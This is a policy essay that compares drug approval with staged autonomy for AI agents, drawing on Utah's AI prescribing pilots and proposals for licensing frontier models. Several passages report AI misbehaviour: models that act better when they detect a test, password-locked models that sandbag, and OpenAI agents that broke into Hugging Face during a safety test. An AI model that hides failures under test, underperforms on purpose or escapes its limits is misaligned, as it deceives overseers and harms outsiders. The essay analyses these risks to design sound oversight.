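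Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's work. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cites this and the small sample as limits on the results, and notes that the state has started an independent review. Matt Pavelle, a Doctronic founder, told the outlet that doctors were still involved but "the AI is still doing all the work". Doctors who only confirm that work may check it less closely.

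The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, has objected that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to use independently. In a letter to the chair of Utah's medical board, it noted that the reviewing doctors had rejected, or asked for more information about, some of the renewals the AI approved. In a later phase, the pharmacy would have received those prescriptions before any doctor saw them.

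### The board that found out afterwards

The sharpest criticism came from a state body, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked on 20 April 2026 that the pilot be suspended immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. Its members argued that renewing a prescription is a clinical decision, because a patient who keeps refilling without an assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

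Utah refused the next day. Its Department of Commerce replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor still checked every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. It also pointed out that the 11 members who signed the letter had not agreed on it in a public meeting, which state law requires.

The state had the better case on suspension, because stopping the pilot while a doctor approves every renewal protects few patients and ends the collection of evidence. The board's complaint about consultation is harder to answer. The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisory committees either, but it generally hears them before deciding. Doctronic's proposal had also promised to share its results with the board.

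The arrangement has since improved. The board now has a working group on AI that meets regularly with the office and comments on proposals before approval, and evaluators from outside the state government will vet new proposals. The presentation to the board mentions about 40 of these. It also includes a request for members to help assess four long-term models for regulating medical AI, including a clinical trial framework and a licence like a doctor's, with a "digital residency" under state supervision.

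### An AI that starts treatment

*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Utah had four AI prescribing pilots by October 2026. Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI may only renew prescriptions, while Nolla Health's AI can diagnose acne and issue the first prescription for it. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* confirms that some patients are already getting acne prescriptions this way.

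Starting a treatment is riskier than continuing one, so the state set narrow limits on almost everything else. The AI can prescribe only creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. It may not prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a very effective acne drug that causes birth defects.

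In Utah's pilot of an AI system that issues initial prescriptions, a doctor approves the prescriptions for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). If none of those patients suffers a serious error, the true rate of serious errors is probably below 3 per cent after the first stage and below 0.6 per cent after the second.

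The state's own description differs in some details. It says two independent doctors must approve each prescription in the first stage, and it describes a monthly audit of at least 10 per cent instead of the weekly sample. It also says that, before the first stage can end, the doctors must agree with the AI at least 95 per cent of the time across "hundreds of cases", and the AI must not miss any hard stop, a rule that should have blocked the prescription. The state adds that missing a benchmark "stops the advance".

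These gates are much better than Doctronic's original ones because a company can fail them, but they are still weaker than they look. If the state applied the 95 per cent test after 100 cases, an AI that doctors agree with 90 per cent of the time would have only about a 6 per cent chance of passing, but one with a true agreement rate of 93 per cent would have about a 29 per cent chance. Testing 300 cases would better separate AIs that meet the standard from those that don't.

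The hard-stop condition has a more serious weakness. Missing a hard stop is the error that matters most, but the AI can make it only with patients who should trigger one. If ten of the first 100 patients are pregnant, under age or otherwise ineligible, an AI that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers could easily bring the ten cases up to 100 by adding invented ineligible patients, provided that the AI cannot tell them from real ones.

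Nolla's pilot also has something close to a stopping rule. The company must report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours. This immediately suspends the AI's autonomy and restores full review by doctors. Doctronic's original agreement has no equivalent. If that company breaks its obligations, the office may ask for fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement ends only if the plan is inadequate.

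### When the doctors step back

Checking a sample of an AI's prescriptions takes doctors less time than checking them all, but it reveals rare errors slowly. Suppose an AI issues 2,000 prescriptions a month and makes a serious error in one of every 1,000, or two a month. Doctors who review 5 per cent of its prescriptions will find a serious error about once every ten months, and doctors who review 10 per cent will find one about every five months.

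Samples do better at catching a sudden decline. If a bad update raises the error rate to one in 100, the AI makes 20 serious errors a month. A 5 per cent sample still has about a 37 per cent chance of missing all of them in the first month, and a 10 per cent sample has about a 13 per cent chance. Reports from patients and pharmacists help, but they help more with acne treatment, where the patient can see a burned cheek, than with a blood pressure drug that has become unsuitable without the patient noticing.

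An update should send an AI back a stage, or at least make it repeat part of its current stage. Doctronic promises continuous improvement in its proposal, including training based on clinical outcomes, but the phases don't restart when the system changes. The AI may therefore change between starting and finishing the second phase.

Every prescription carries the name of a licensed doctor, even when nobody checks it. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged, but its agreement with Doctronic is more lenient. In that agreement, the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, and companies must either carry insurance for the AI's mistakes or set aside their own money to cover them.

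All the pilots expire after a first term of up to 12 months unless the state extends them, which it may do twice, for a year each time. Doctronic's first term began in October 2025, about three months before its launch, leaving only about nine months of use to complete all three phases. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) avoids this problem for Nolla by starting its 12 months on the day customers can use the AI.

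An expiry date puts pressure on a company to finish, but the state still has to decide what to do at the end. Neither pilot compares its patients with similar patients who saw a doctor. After a year, officials will know how often doctors agreed with the AI and how many people complained, but not whether patients' skin or blood pressure was better than it would have been otherwise. In a state short of doctors, the relevant comparison might be with patients who ran out of tablets because they couldn't get an appointment. The AI could have better results than that, but the state would have no data to show it.

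### Learner plates

Britain may adopt staged authorisation more widely. In September 2026 its National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare recommended that medical AI systems start under tight limits, which regulators would relax as evidence from use accumulates. The commission compared this to learner plates, the red L that new drivers in Britain display on their cars.

The comparison with learner drivers is a demanding one. A British learner can practise with a parent in the passenger seat, but a state examiner decides whether to award the licence after a test on real roads, and hours of practice don't count towards the result. New drivers who collect six penalty points within two years of passing lose their licence and have to start again as learners.

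An independent examiner tests learner drivers, but in Doctronic's first phase an interested party did the assessment, and independent review came later. Utah's rules for Nolla are closer to a driving test because they include a pass mark and an automatic return to supervision. But a driving examiner has seen thousands of learners and knows which mistakes lead to crashes. Nobody has that experience with prescribing AI yet, so regulators would have to revise the early tests as they learned which errors harmed patients.

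### Use before authorisation

Under its TEMPO pilot, announced in December 2025, the US FDA may allow selected manufacturers to offer digital devices for chronic conditions, including medical software, before authorisation while they collect and report data on how the devices perform with real patients. The agency planned to choose up to about ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas, which include heart and metabolic disease, joint and muscle problems, and mental health.

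TEMPO resembles accelerated approval, but a drug needs trial evidence before it can be sold under accelerated approval, whereas a TEMPO device can reach patients while the FDA refrains from enforcing the authorisation requirement. Allowing early use is easier to defend for an app that coaches people with back pain than for one that adjusts insulin doses. Limiting the number of manufacturers somewhat reduces how many patients are exposed, but a single app can reach far more people than a Phase 3 trial.

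A manufacturer whose device is already in use has the same reason to delay as a company with an unconfirmed drug. Real-world data can also mislead if patients who improve keep using an app and others delete it. The two most valuable additions to a scheme like this are therefore a fixed date by which the manufacturer must apply for ordinary authorisation and a comparison group that it sets up before the device becomes popular. The FDA can, however, end its forbearance without a withdrawal case like Makena's, because there is no approval to withdraw.

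### A gate that the developer holds

In autumn 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over doubts about whether the model kept to its permissions. This was a different kind of gate, because the June 2026 executive order had made government testing voluntary, leaving OpenAI to decide whether to wait and for how long.

Developers' own decisions still matter. Companies abandon most failed drugs during trials, before any regulator makes a final decision, and they can act quickly because they see the results first.

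A drug company that stops developing a drug knows that a regulator would see the same data and could refuse approval, whereas a developer that holds back an AI model has no outside standard to meet. The developer can lower its own standard if a competitor releases something better, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the model had improved or the standard had dropped. Publishing the tests that decide what a model is permitted to do, and the required score, before the results are in would remove much of that doubt with little burden on the developer.

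OpenAI's gate also applied to the whole model, whereas Utah's gates can be compared with the drug system point by point because they apply to one product doing one job.

| Device | Drug approval in the United States | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure or autonomy grows in steps | Yes, over three phases | Yes, after 250 prescriptions in each drug group, then 1,000 patients | Yes, after 100 and 500 patients |
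| Pass mark set in advance | Yes, in the trial plan | Not in the original agreement | 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Comparison group | Usually, in later trials | No | No |
| Patients' health decides whether the next step begins | Usually for full approval, though surrogates are common | No | No, apart from severe adverse events |
| Someone outside the company checks the evidence | Yes, FDA staff | Independent review, begun after launch | Yes, outside auditors |
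| Permission expires | No | After 12 months, with up to two extensions | After 12 months, with up to two extensions |
| Serious harm triggers an automatic step back | Only during trials, under stopping rules | Not in the original agreement | Yes, to full review by doctors |
| Regulator can end permission at once, without a hearing | Rarely, once a drug is on sale | Yes | Yes |

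## Whether the comparison holds

Utah borrowed several devices from drug regulation for its prescribing pilots. How well those devices work for AI agents in general depends on how far an agent resembles a drug. The case for borrowing them is that phased trials, and a regulator's power to refuse, have kept most useless and dangerous drugs away from most patients, so similar steps should contain the mistakes of AI agents. That inference needs six premises:

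1. The thing people test is the thing they later use.
2. Its harms are of known kinds and happen often enough to count.
3. It does not react to the test.
4. Each case is independent of the others, and harm stays with the people exposed.
5. Someone other than the developer sees the evidence and can refuse.
6. The delay is worth its cost.

Carpenter and Ezell asked a narrower question, whether approval regulation would suit the release of the most advanced AI models. They describe the conditions it relies on in medicine. Regulators can identify the product and the firms that make it, measure its risks, and see whether a firm has run a test or put something on sale. There are few enough companies for officials to watch, and doctors enforce their own standards. Advanced AI meets these conditions poorly. The two largest obstacles the paper identifies are that officials would struggle to enforce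 testing rules and that there are no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule the idea out, because the FDA's own powers took decades to develop. Under a 1906 law, American officials could inspect drugs on sale and remove them, but could not keep a new one off the market. They gained that power in the 1930s, and sponsors did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Pharmacology and the statistics of trials developed alongside the law. European regulators were more lenient than the FDA for a long time but later moved towards its standards, although competition between countries might have been expected to loosen standards.

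### Changing the product after the test

A tablet sold today contains the same molecule as the tablets in its trials, so doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients. AI agents change much more often. The developer updates the model, and the company that uses it adds tools, instructions and access to new systems. Carpenter and Ezell point out that anyone from developer to user can alter a model's behaviour by training it further or building other software around it. This makes it hard to decide when a changed model counts as a new product, or whether an accident with one version is evidence about another.

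The usual answer is to require a new approval after any material change. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving advanced models in the United States, would make a developer that retrains its model during the approval process repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. Automated tests are easy to repeat, but gathering new evidence from live use would take months. Drug regulators let the maker of a generic drug rely on the original's trials if it shows that its version reaches the blood at the same rate and in the same amount. AI developers have no comparable measurement to show that two versions of a model will act alike.

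Changes to the product are a bigger problem for approving releases than for staging autonomy. A regulator who approves a release can't foresee every tool that customers will later attach to the model, whereas a licence for autonomy can name one version, one set of tools and one set of systems. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that brought together specialists on the FDA and on AI, likewise concluded that the FDA's methods translate most directly to particular applications. The company needs control over the version it runs, because if its supplier replaces the model, the company may be running an unlicensed agent without knowing it.

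### Harms nobody has listed

In 1937 an American company dissolved a drug for throat infections in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. Its laboratory had checked only the product's flavour, appearance and smell. More than 100 people died, as *Certified Safe* recounts, and the next year Congress required evidence of safety before sale. Drug reviewers today have a long list of known dangers, including liver damage and heart damage from cancer drugs, which now has its own medical specialty.

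Aircraft regulators also work from lists of requirements. Under American rules, a plane's emergency lights must keep working for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380 alone. *Certified Safe* bases its proposal mainly on the FAA and would have a regulator write such a list for each advanced AI model. But nobody knows how to write an equally precise rule against an AI model helping to start an epidemic, and *Certified Safe* counts making a complete list among its hardest unsolved problems.

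Some AI harms are easy to name but hard to assign a probability to, and others have not occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, is better at finding the harms people can already name. Carpenter and Ezell compare it with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices, so institutions that later failed had passed them.

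Drug regulators have never had a complete list of possible harms. They protect people from unknown dangers mainly by limiting exposure, which is why TGN1412 injured only six men. Limiting an AI agent's autonomy can also protect against unknown dangers. An agent with no password for the payment system can't damage it, even through a fault nobody has imagined, as long as the barrier holds. A regulator deciding whether to approve a model's release has to judge in advance what it might do in every setting, so unlisted harms are a much bigger problem for release approval than for staged autonomy.

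Neither scheme works well for harms that are enormous and very rare. If an agent destroys a company's records once in a million tasks, 3,000 clean results will almost certainly not reveal the problem, and the company may not recover from the first failure. Carpenter and Ezell see the same limit to learning by trial and error, since society may struggle to recover from the most severe harms. Counting near misses, as airlines do, is a partial remedy. For an agent, these would include attempts to run a forbidden command and deletions that a safeguard blocked. But near misses are only a surrogate for disasters, and can be as misleading as test scores. Where nobody could repair the worst outcome, a company may do better to ban the action permanently than to allow it at the highest stage of autonomy.

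### An agent that recognises a test

A blood pressure tablet works the same way inside or outside a trial, though patients and doctors may behave differently, which is one reason for blinding them. An AI model may itself behave differently when it is tested. Carpenter and Ezell noted the concern in 2024 that training might lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use. Since then, developers and outside testers have found models that write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and in some experiments the models behaved better when they did so. It remains hard to say how much this distorts results, because a model may detect signs of a test without writing about them.

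Volkswagen similarly fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road. An AI developer could also cheat deliberately. *Certified Safe* cites research on models that perform like weaker ones until someone enters a password. But a model might also learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it. In that case, there would be no fraud for an employee to confess to, as one at Volkswagen eventually did.

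If an agent behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can greatly underestimate how often it fails. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests in ten and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks it in 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be real. In 1,000 tests, it will mistake about 100 for real work and break the rule in about one of them. On average, the testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the true rate, and they have a 37 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Running 10,000 tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

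Monitoring an agent in real use adds real cases, which don't look like tests. It also lets a company compare how the agent behaves at work and in tests, and a difference between the two is itself a warning sign. Researchers can also examine the model's internals, although in 2024 Carpenter and Ezell still considered it an open question whether such methods gave useful evidence about large models.

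This objection applies more strongly to release approval, which depends mostly on tests done before use. But staged autonomy has a similar problem, because its stages differ in how closely people supervise the agent. If an engineer approves every change in the first stage, and the agent is told this in its instructions, it may not keep behaving well once the approvals stop.

The company can make the stages look alike to the agent. In every stage, the agent would send its commands to the same software, which would carry out some at once and hold others for an engineer, without indicating which. After the approvals end, engineers would keep reviewing a secretly chosen sample. An agent that behaves well only because someone might be checking is still safe enough for many jobs, as long as the checking continues. But it isn't safe for actions that do all their damage before anyone reviews them.

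### What 3,000 tasks are worth

Copies of an AI agent tend to repeat each other's mistakes, whereas one patient's liver failure does not make another's more likely, apart from what it reveals about the drug.

Trial statisticians face a milder form of this when they assign whole hospitals or villages to a treatment, since patients in one place tend to resemble each other. They use a correction that also works for agents. Let n be the number of cases, σ² the variance of each result, and r the correlation between any two of them. The variance of the average result is then:

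(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent cases, r is zero and the variance is σ²/n. The correlated cases therefore carry only as much information about the average as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 3,000 tasks and a correlation of just 0.01, the effective sample size is about 97.

Even a correlation this small can matter, and it can arise quite easily. Suppose the 3,000 incidents in the server agent's third stage consist of 100 kinds of fault, with 30 incidents of each, and the agent always handles a given kind in the same way. The chance that two randomly chosen incidents are of the same kind is about 1 per cent, which gives a correlation of about 0.01. The 3,000 incidents then amount to only 100 separate tests. If all the results are clean, then by the rule of three the agent could still fail on up to about 3 per cent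 of kinds, and therefore of incidents. The table applies the same reasoning to other correlations.

| Correlation between results | Independent cases that 3,000 tasks are worth | After a clean record, failure rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 750 | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 97 | 3% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 14% |

Repeating familiar tasks adds little evidence. As the number of tasks n grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, so with a correlation r of 0.01, even a million tasks provide no more evidence than 100 independent ones. The company would learn more from 50 new kinds of fault than from another 3,000 incidents of the old kinds. It has seen too few serious failures to know their true correlation, but it can check whether lesser failures cluster in particular kinds of incident.

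The formula also doesn't account for faults that affect every copy at once. A particular date, or a malicious message that all the agents read, might trigger a mistake that never appeared in earlier results. Limiting the number of copies protects against this better than a longer record does.

One advantage of shared faults is that people can fix them everywhere at once. After a fault appeared on one Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024, the FAA grounded all of them until inspectors had checked them. Drug reactions lack this advantage, because treating one patient doesn't cure the others. But repairing an agent changes the product, so the repair needs testing too.

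If each company runs its own staged autonomy scheme, faults shared by every copy of a model are harder to control than they would be through release approval. A thousand companies might each limit themselves to ten copies of the same model, but nobody would be limiting the total of 10,000. The developer or a regulator could see that total, but a single customer can't.

### Harm to people outside the trial

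The men in the London and Rennes trials had agreed to take part, and the drugs harmed nobody else. Carpenter and Ezell warn that the risks from AI may be contagious, spreading beyond its users. 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, that a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code, during a safety test. Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that members of Congress proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models in July 2026, after a hack by an OpenAI model.

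A test of an agent can therefore injure people who never agreed to it. The agents' escape from the test also matters because much of the case for staged autonomy assumes that limits on an agent hold while evidence accumulates. A drug can't raise its own dose, but a capable agent may find a way round a limit that exists only in its instructions or in weak software. Each stage therefore needs barriers that experts have tried to break before anyone tests the agent's conduct.

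Even when an agent stays within its limits, the people it affects may not be the ones who chose it. The AI Now Institute distinguishes the users of an AI system, such as an employer or a bank, from the people they use it on. A bank could promote a loan agent through every stage because the bank's losses were low, even though the agent wrongly refused hundreds of applicants. The bank should count those refusals as failures, and an ethics board like the ones that review drug trials might require it to.

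Some medicines, such as vaccines made from live viruses, also pose a contagious risk, and regulators manage it because specialists know many of the warning signs. The spread of AI harm causes the most trouble for release approval, since a model refused in one country can still do damage there after it is released in another. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules matter much more for AI than for medicines. For an agent working inside a single hospital or bank, national rules cover most of the people at risk.

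### Who sees the evidence and who can refuse

Drug companies run their own trials, but the FDA analyzes the data itself. Its results sometimes contradict the company's, as another AI Now Institute publication notes, and the agency can then refuse approval. The institute argues that this power is greatest before a product reaches the market, when the company most needs the regulator's consent. The four years it took to withdraw Makena support this argument.

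*Certified Safe* proposes two such gates for an AI regulator. The scheme covers any model whose training will use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Before training, the developer would have to predict how capable the model will be at several points during training and show that it can keep the model secure. The regulator could pause training if the model far exceeded the predictions. Before deployment, the developer would have to show that the model meets every listed requirement. The regulator would have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the tests, preferably without telling the developer which ones.

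Drug regulation does not require approval before a drug is first made, and hardly needs to, because a failed drug does little harm if nobody takes it. But an AI model is worth stealing even if it has not been released, and its developer can use it internally as soon as it is trained.

The leading developers are planning a looser arrangement. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors.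 Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that its enforcement powers are still undefined.

The planned body is modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency oversees it. The AI companies had also wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. 李 adds that the working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, and that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside its first round of assessments. Some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to these competitors.

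| Arrangement | Who runs the tests | Who else examines the results | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA approval | The drug's sponsor | FDA staff, who reanalyse the data | The FDA |
| *Certified Safe* | The developer, with a sample repeated by the regulator | The regulator | The regulator, before training and before deployment |
| Planned Standards Authority | Outside testers, and perhaps the body itself | Auditors certified by the body | Not settled |
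| Self-regulation by one company | The developer | Anyone the developer invites | The developer |

Laws could strengthen the outside check. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would also place outside evaluators inside the leading companies, and OpenAI backs it. But Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. California already has a transparency law for advanced AI, and in *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how the state carries it out to influence rules elsewhere.

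Inspection may achieve little without the power to refuse approval. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty on companies to fix the faults testers find. Publishing a bad result might embarrass a developer into waiting, but one that is losing ground to a competitor may go ahead anyway.

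A regulator with a veto can fail too. Industry fees pay for much of the FDA's reviewing, and the AI Now Institute objects that the agency has to present its budgets to the companies whose products it judges. Regulators also depend on what companies tell them. In 2014 Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the 737 MAX from a requirement, and later concealed what it knew about an unsafe system. Two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people. Even drug companies often leave promised research undone. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later the sponsors had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research.

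These failures are a reason to check company data, but they don't show that a veto is useless. A drug company that misleads the FDA must face the same officials with its next product, and Carpenter and Ezell think this gives even profitable firms a strong incentive to behave well. AI developers release new models far more often, so their incentive could be stronger. Regulators would need many more inspectors, though. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI.

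Who should decide is a harder question for staged autonomy than for release. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, but many thousands may use them as agents. No agency could examine each agent's record, and Carpenter and Ezell note that companies further down the chain often have less expertise and less information about the model than its developer. In medicine, doctors and insurers act as a second check by refusing to prescribe or pay for a doubtful drug. The AI Now Institute finds no comparable group in AI with a professional duty to the people affected.

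Self-regulation is more defensible when a company is itself harmed by its agent's mistakes, such as an outage on its internal servers. It is much less defensible in a hospital or a bank, but those already have regulators, who could ask for an agent's record as Utah's officials do. The largest gap in oversight is inside the AI developers, where the most capable agents may well do their first unsupervised work. *Certified Safe* counts secret internal use among the hardest violations to detect.

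### What the delay costs

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the American drug law of 1962, which required sponsors to prove that their drugs worked, had done patients more harm than good. The number of new drugs each year fell by more than half after the law passed, and Peltzman found little sign that many useless drugs had been on sale before. Others later found that new drugs had also become scarcer in Britain, though by less, so the law was probably only part of the cause. Peltzman's argument became known as the drug lag argument.

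*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, written in reply to Kevin Hassett's remark about approving AI models like drugs, applies the same reasoning to AI. Its main example is propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure, and the article cites estimates that delays to drugs of this type cause thousands of deaths a year. It argues that officials are too cautious because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but not for the deaths that a delay causes. But delays can also prevent disasters, and the people they protect are as hard to identify as those who die waiting for a drug. Thalidomide is the obvious example. The FDA held back the drug in the early 1960s, and the United States had 17 known cases of the birth defects it caused, compared with thousands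 elsewhere.

The article's point about time is stronger. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model may be out of date in 10 to 15 months. Even a one-year review would use up most of a model's useful life, and for an advanced model it would delay many different uses at once. The article also argues that large companies can afford delays and lawyers while start-ups can't, and that requiring permission for software that produces speech may violate the First Amendment.

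Staged autonomy avoids much of this loss because people can use the agent during the tests, whereas patients outside a drug trial usually get none of the drug's benefit. Even in the first stage, when a person at the hypothetical company approves every change the server agent makes, 20-minute checks replace two-hour repairs. The company therefore saves five-sixths of the work and loses the remaining sixth to the delay. The objection about speech is also weaker, since a limit on deleting databases restricts what an agent does, not what anyone may say or read.

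The saving is smaller when a person is the bottleneck. If attackers use AI agents that act in seconds, a defence that waits 20 minutes for an engineer may be useless. People are also the bottleneck in any job that needs more copies of the AI than they can supervise. For these uses, the company might let the AI act without approval when staff can easily undo the action, such as disconnecting a suspicious computer from the network, and require approval for everything else.

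Short model lifetimes are also a problem for staged autonomy. The server agent's conditional licence takes eleven months to confirm, by which time its developer may have replaced the model twice. The company can shorten the wait for routine permissions, where a mistake would do little harm, but not for the most dangerous ones.

Staging can favour large companies in a way that release approval does not. A business with 100 incidents a month would need two and a half years to collect the 3,000 that the invented company collects in a few months. Small businesses could pool their records, but their systems differ, so a clean result at one is weaker evidence about the others. Small businesses might therefore have to keep approving their agents' changes long after larger competitors had stopped.

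Both Peltzman's argument and the reply to it depend on how easily people can reverse a mistake. If staff can undo an agent's error in minutes, a long wait for proof probably does more harm than good, and the company should let the agent try. If the error would be permanent or would harm strangers, the wait is worth a few months of an engineer's time.
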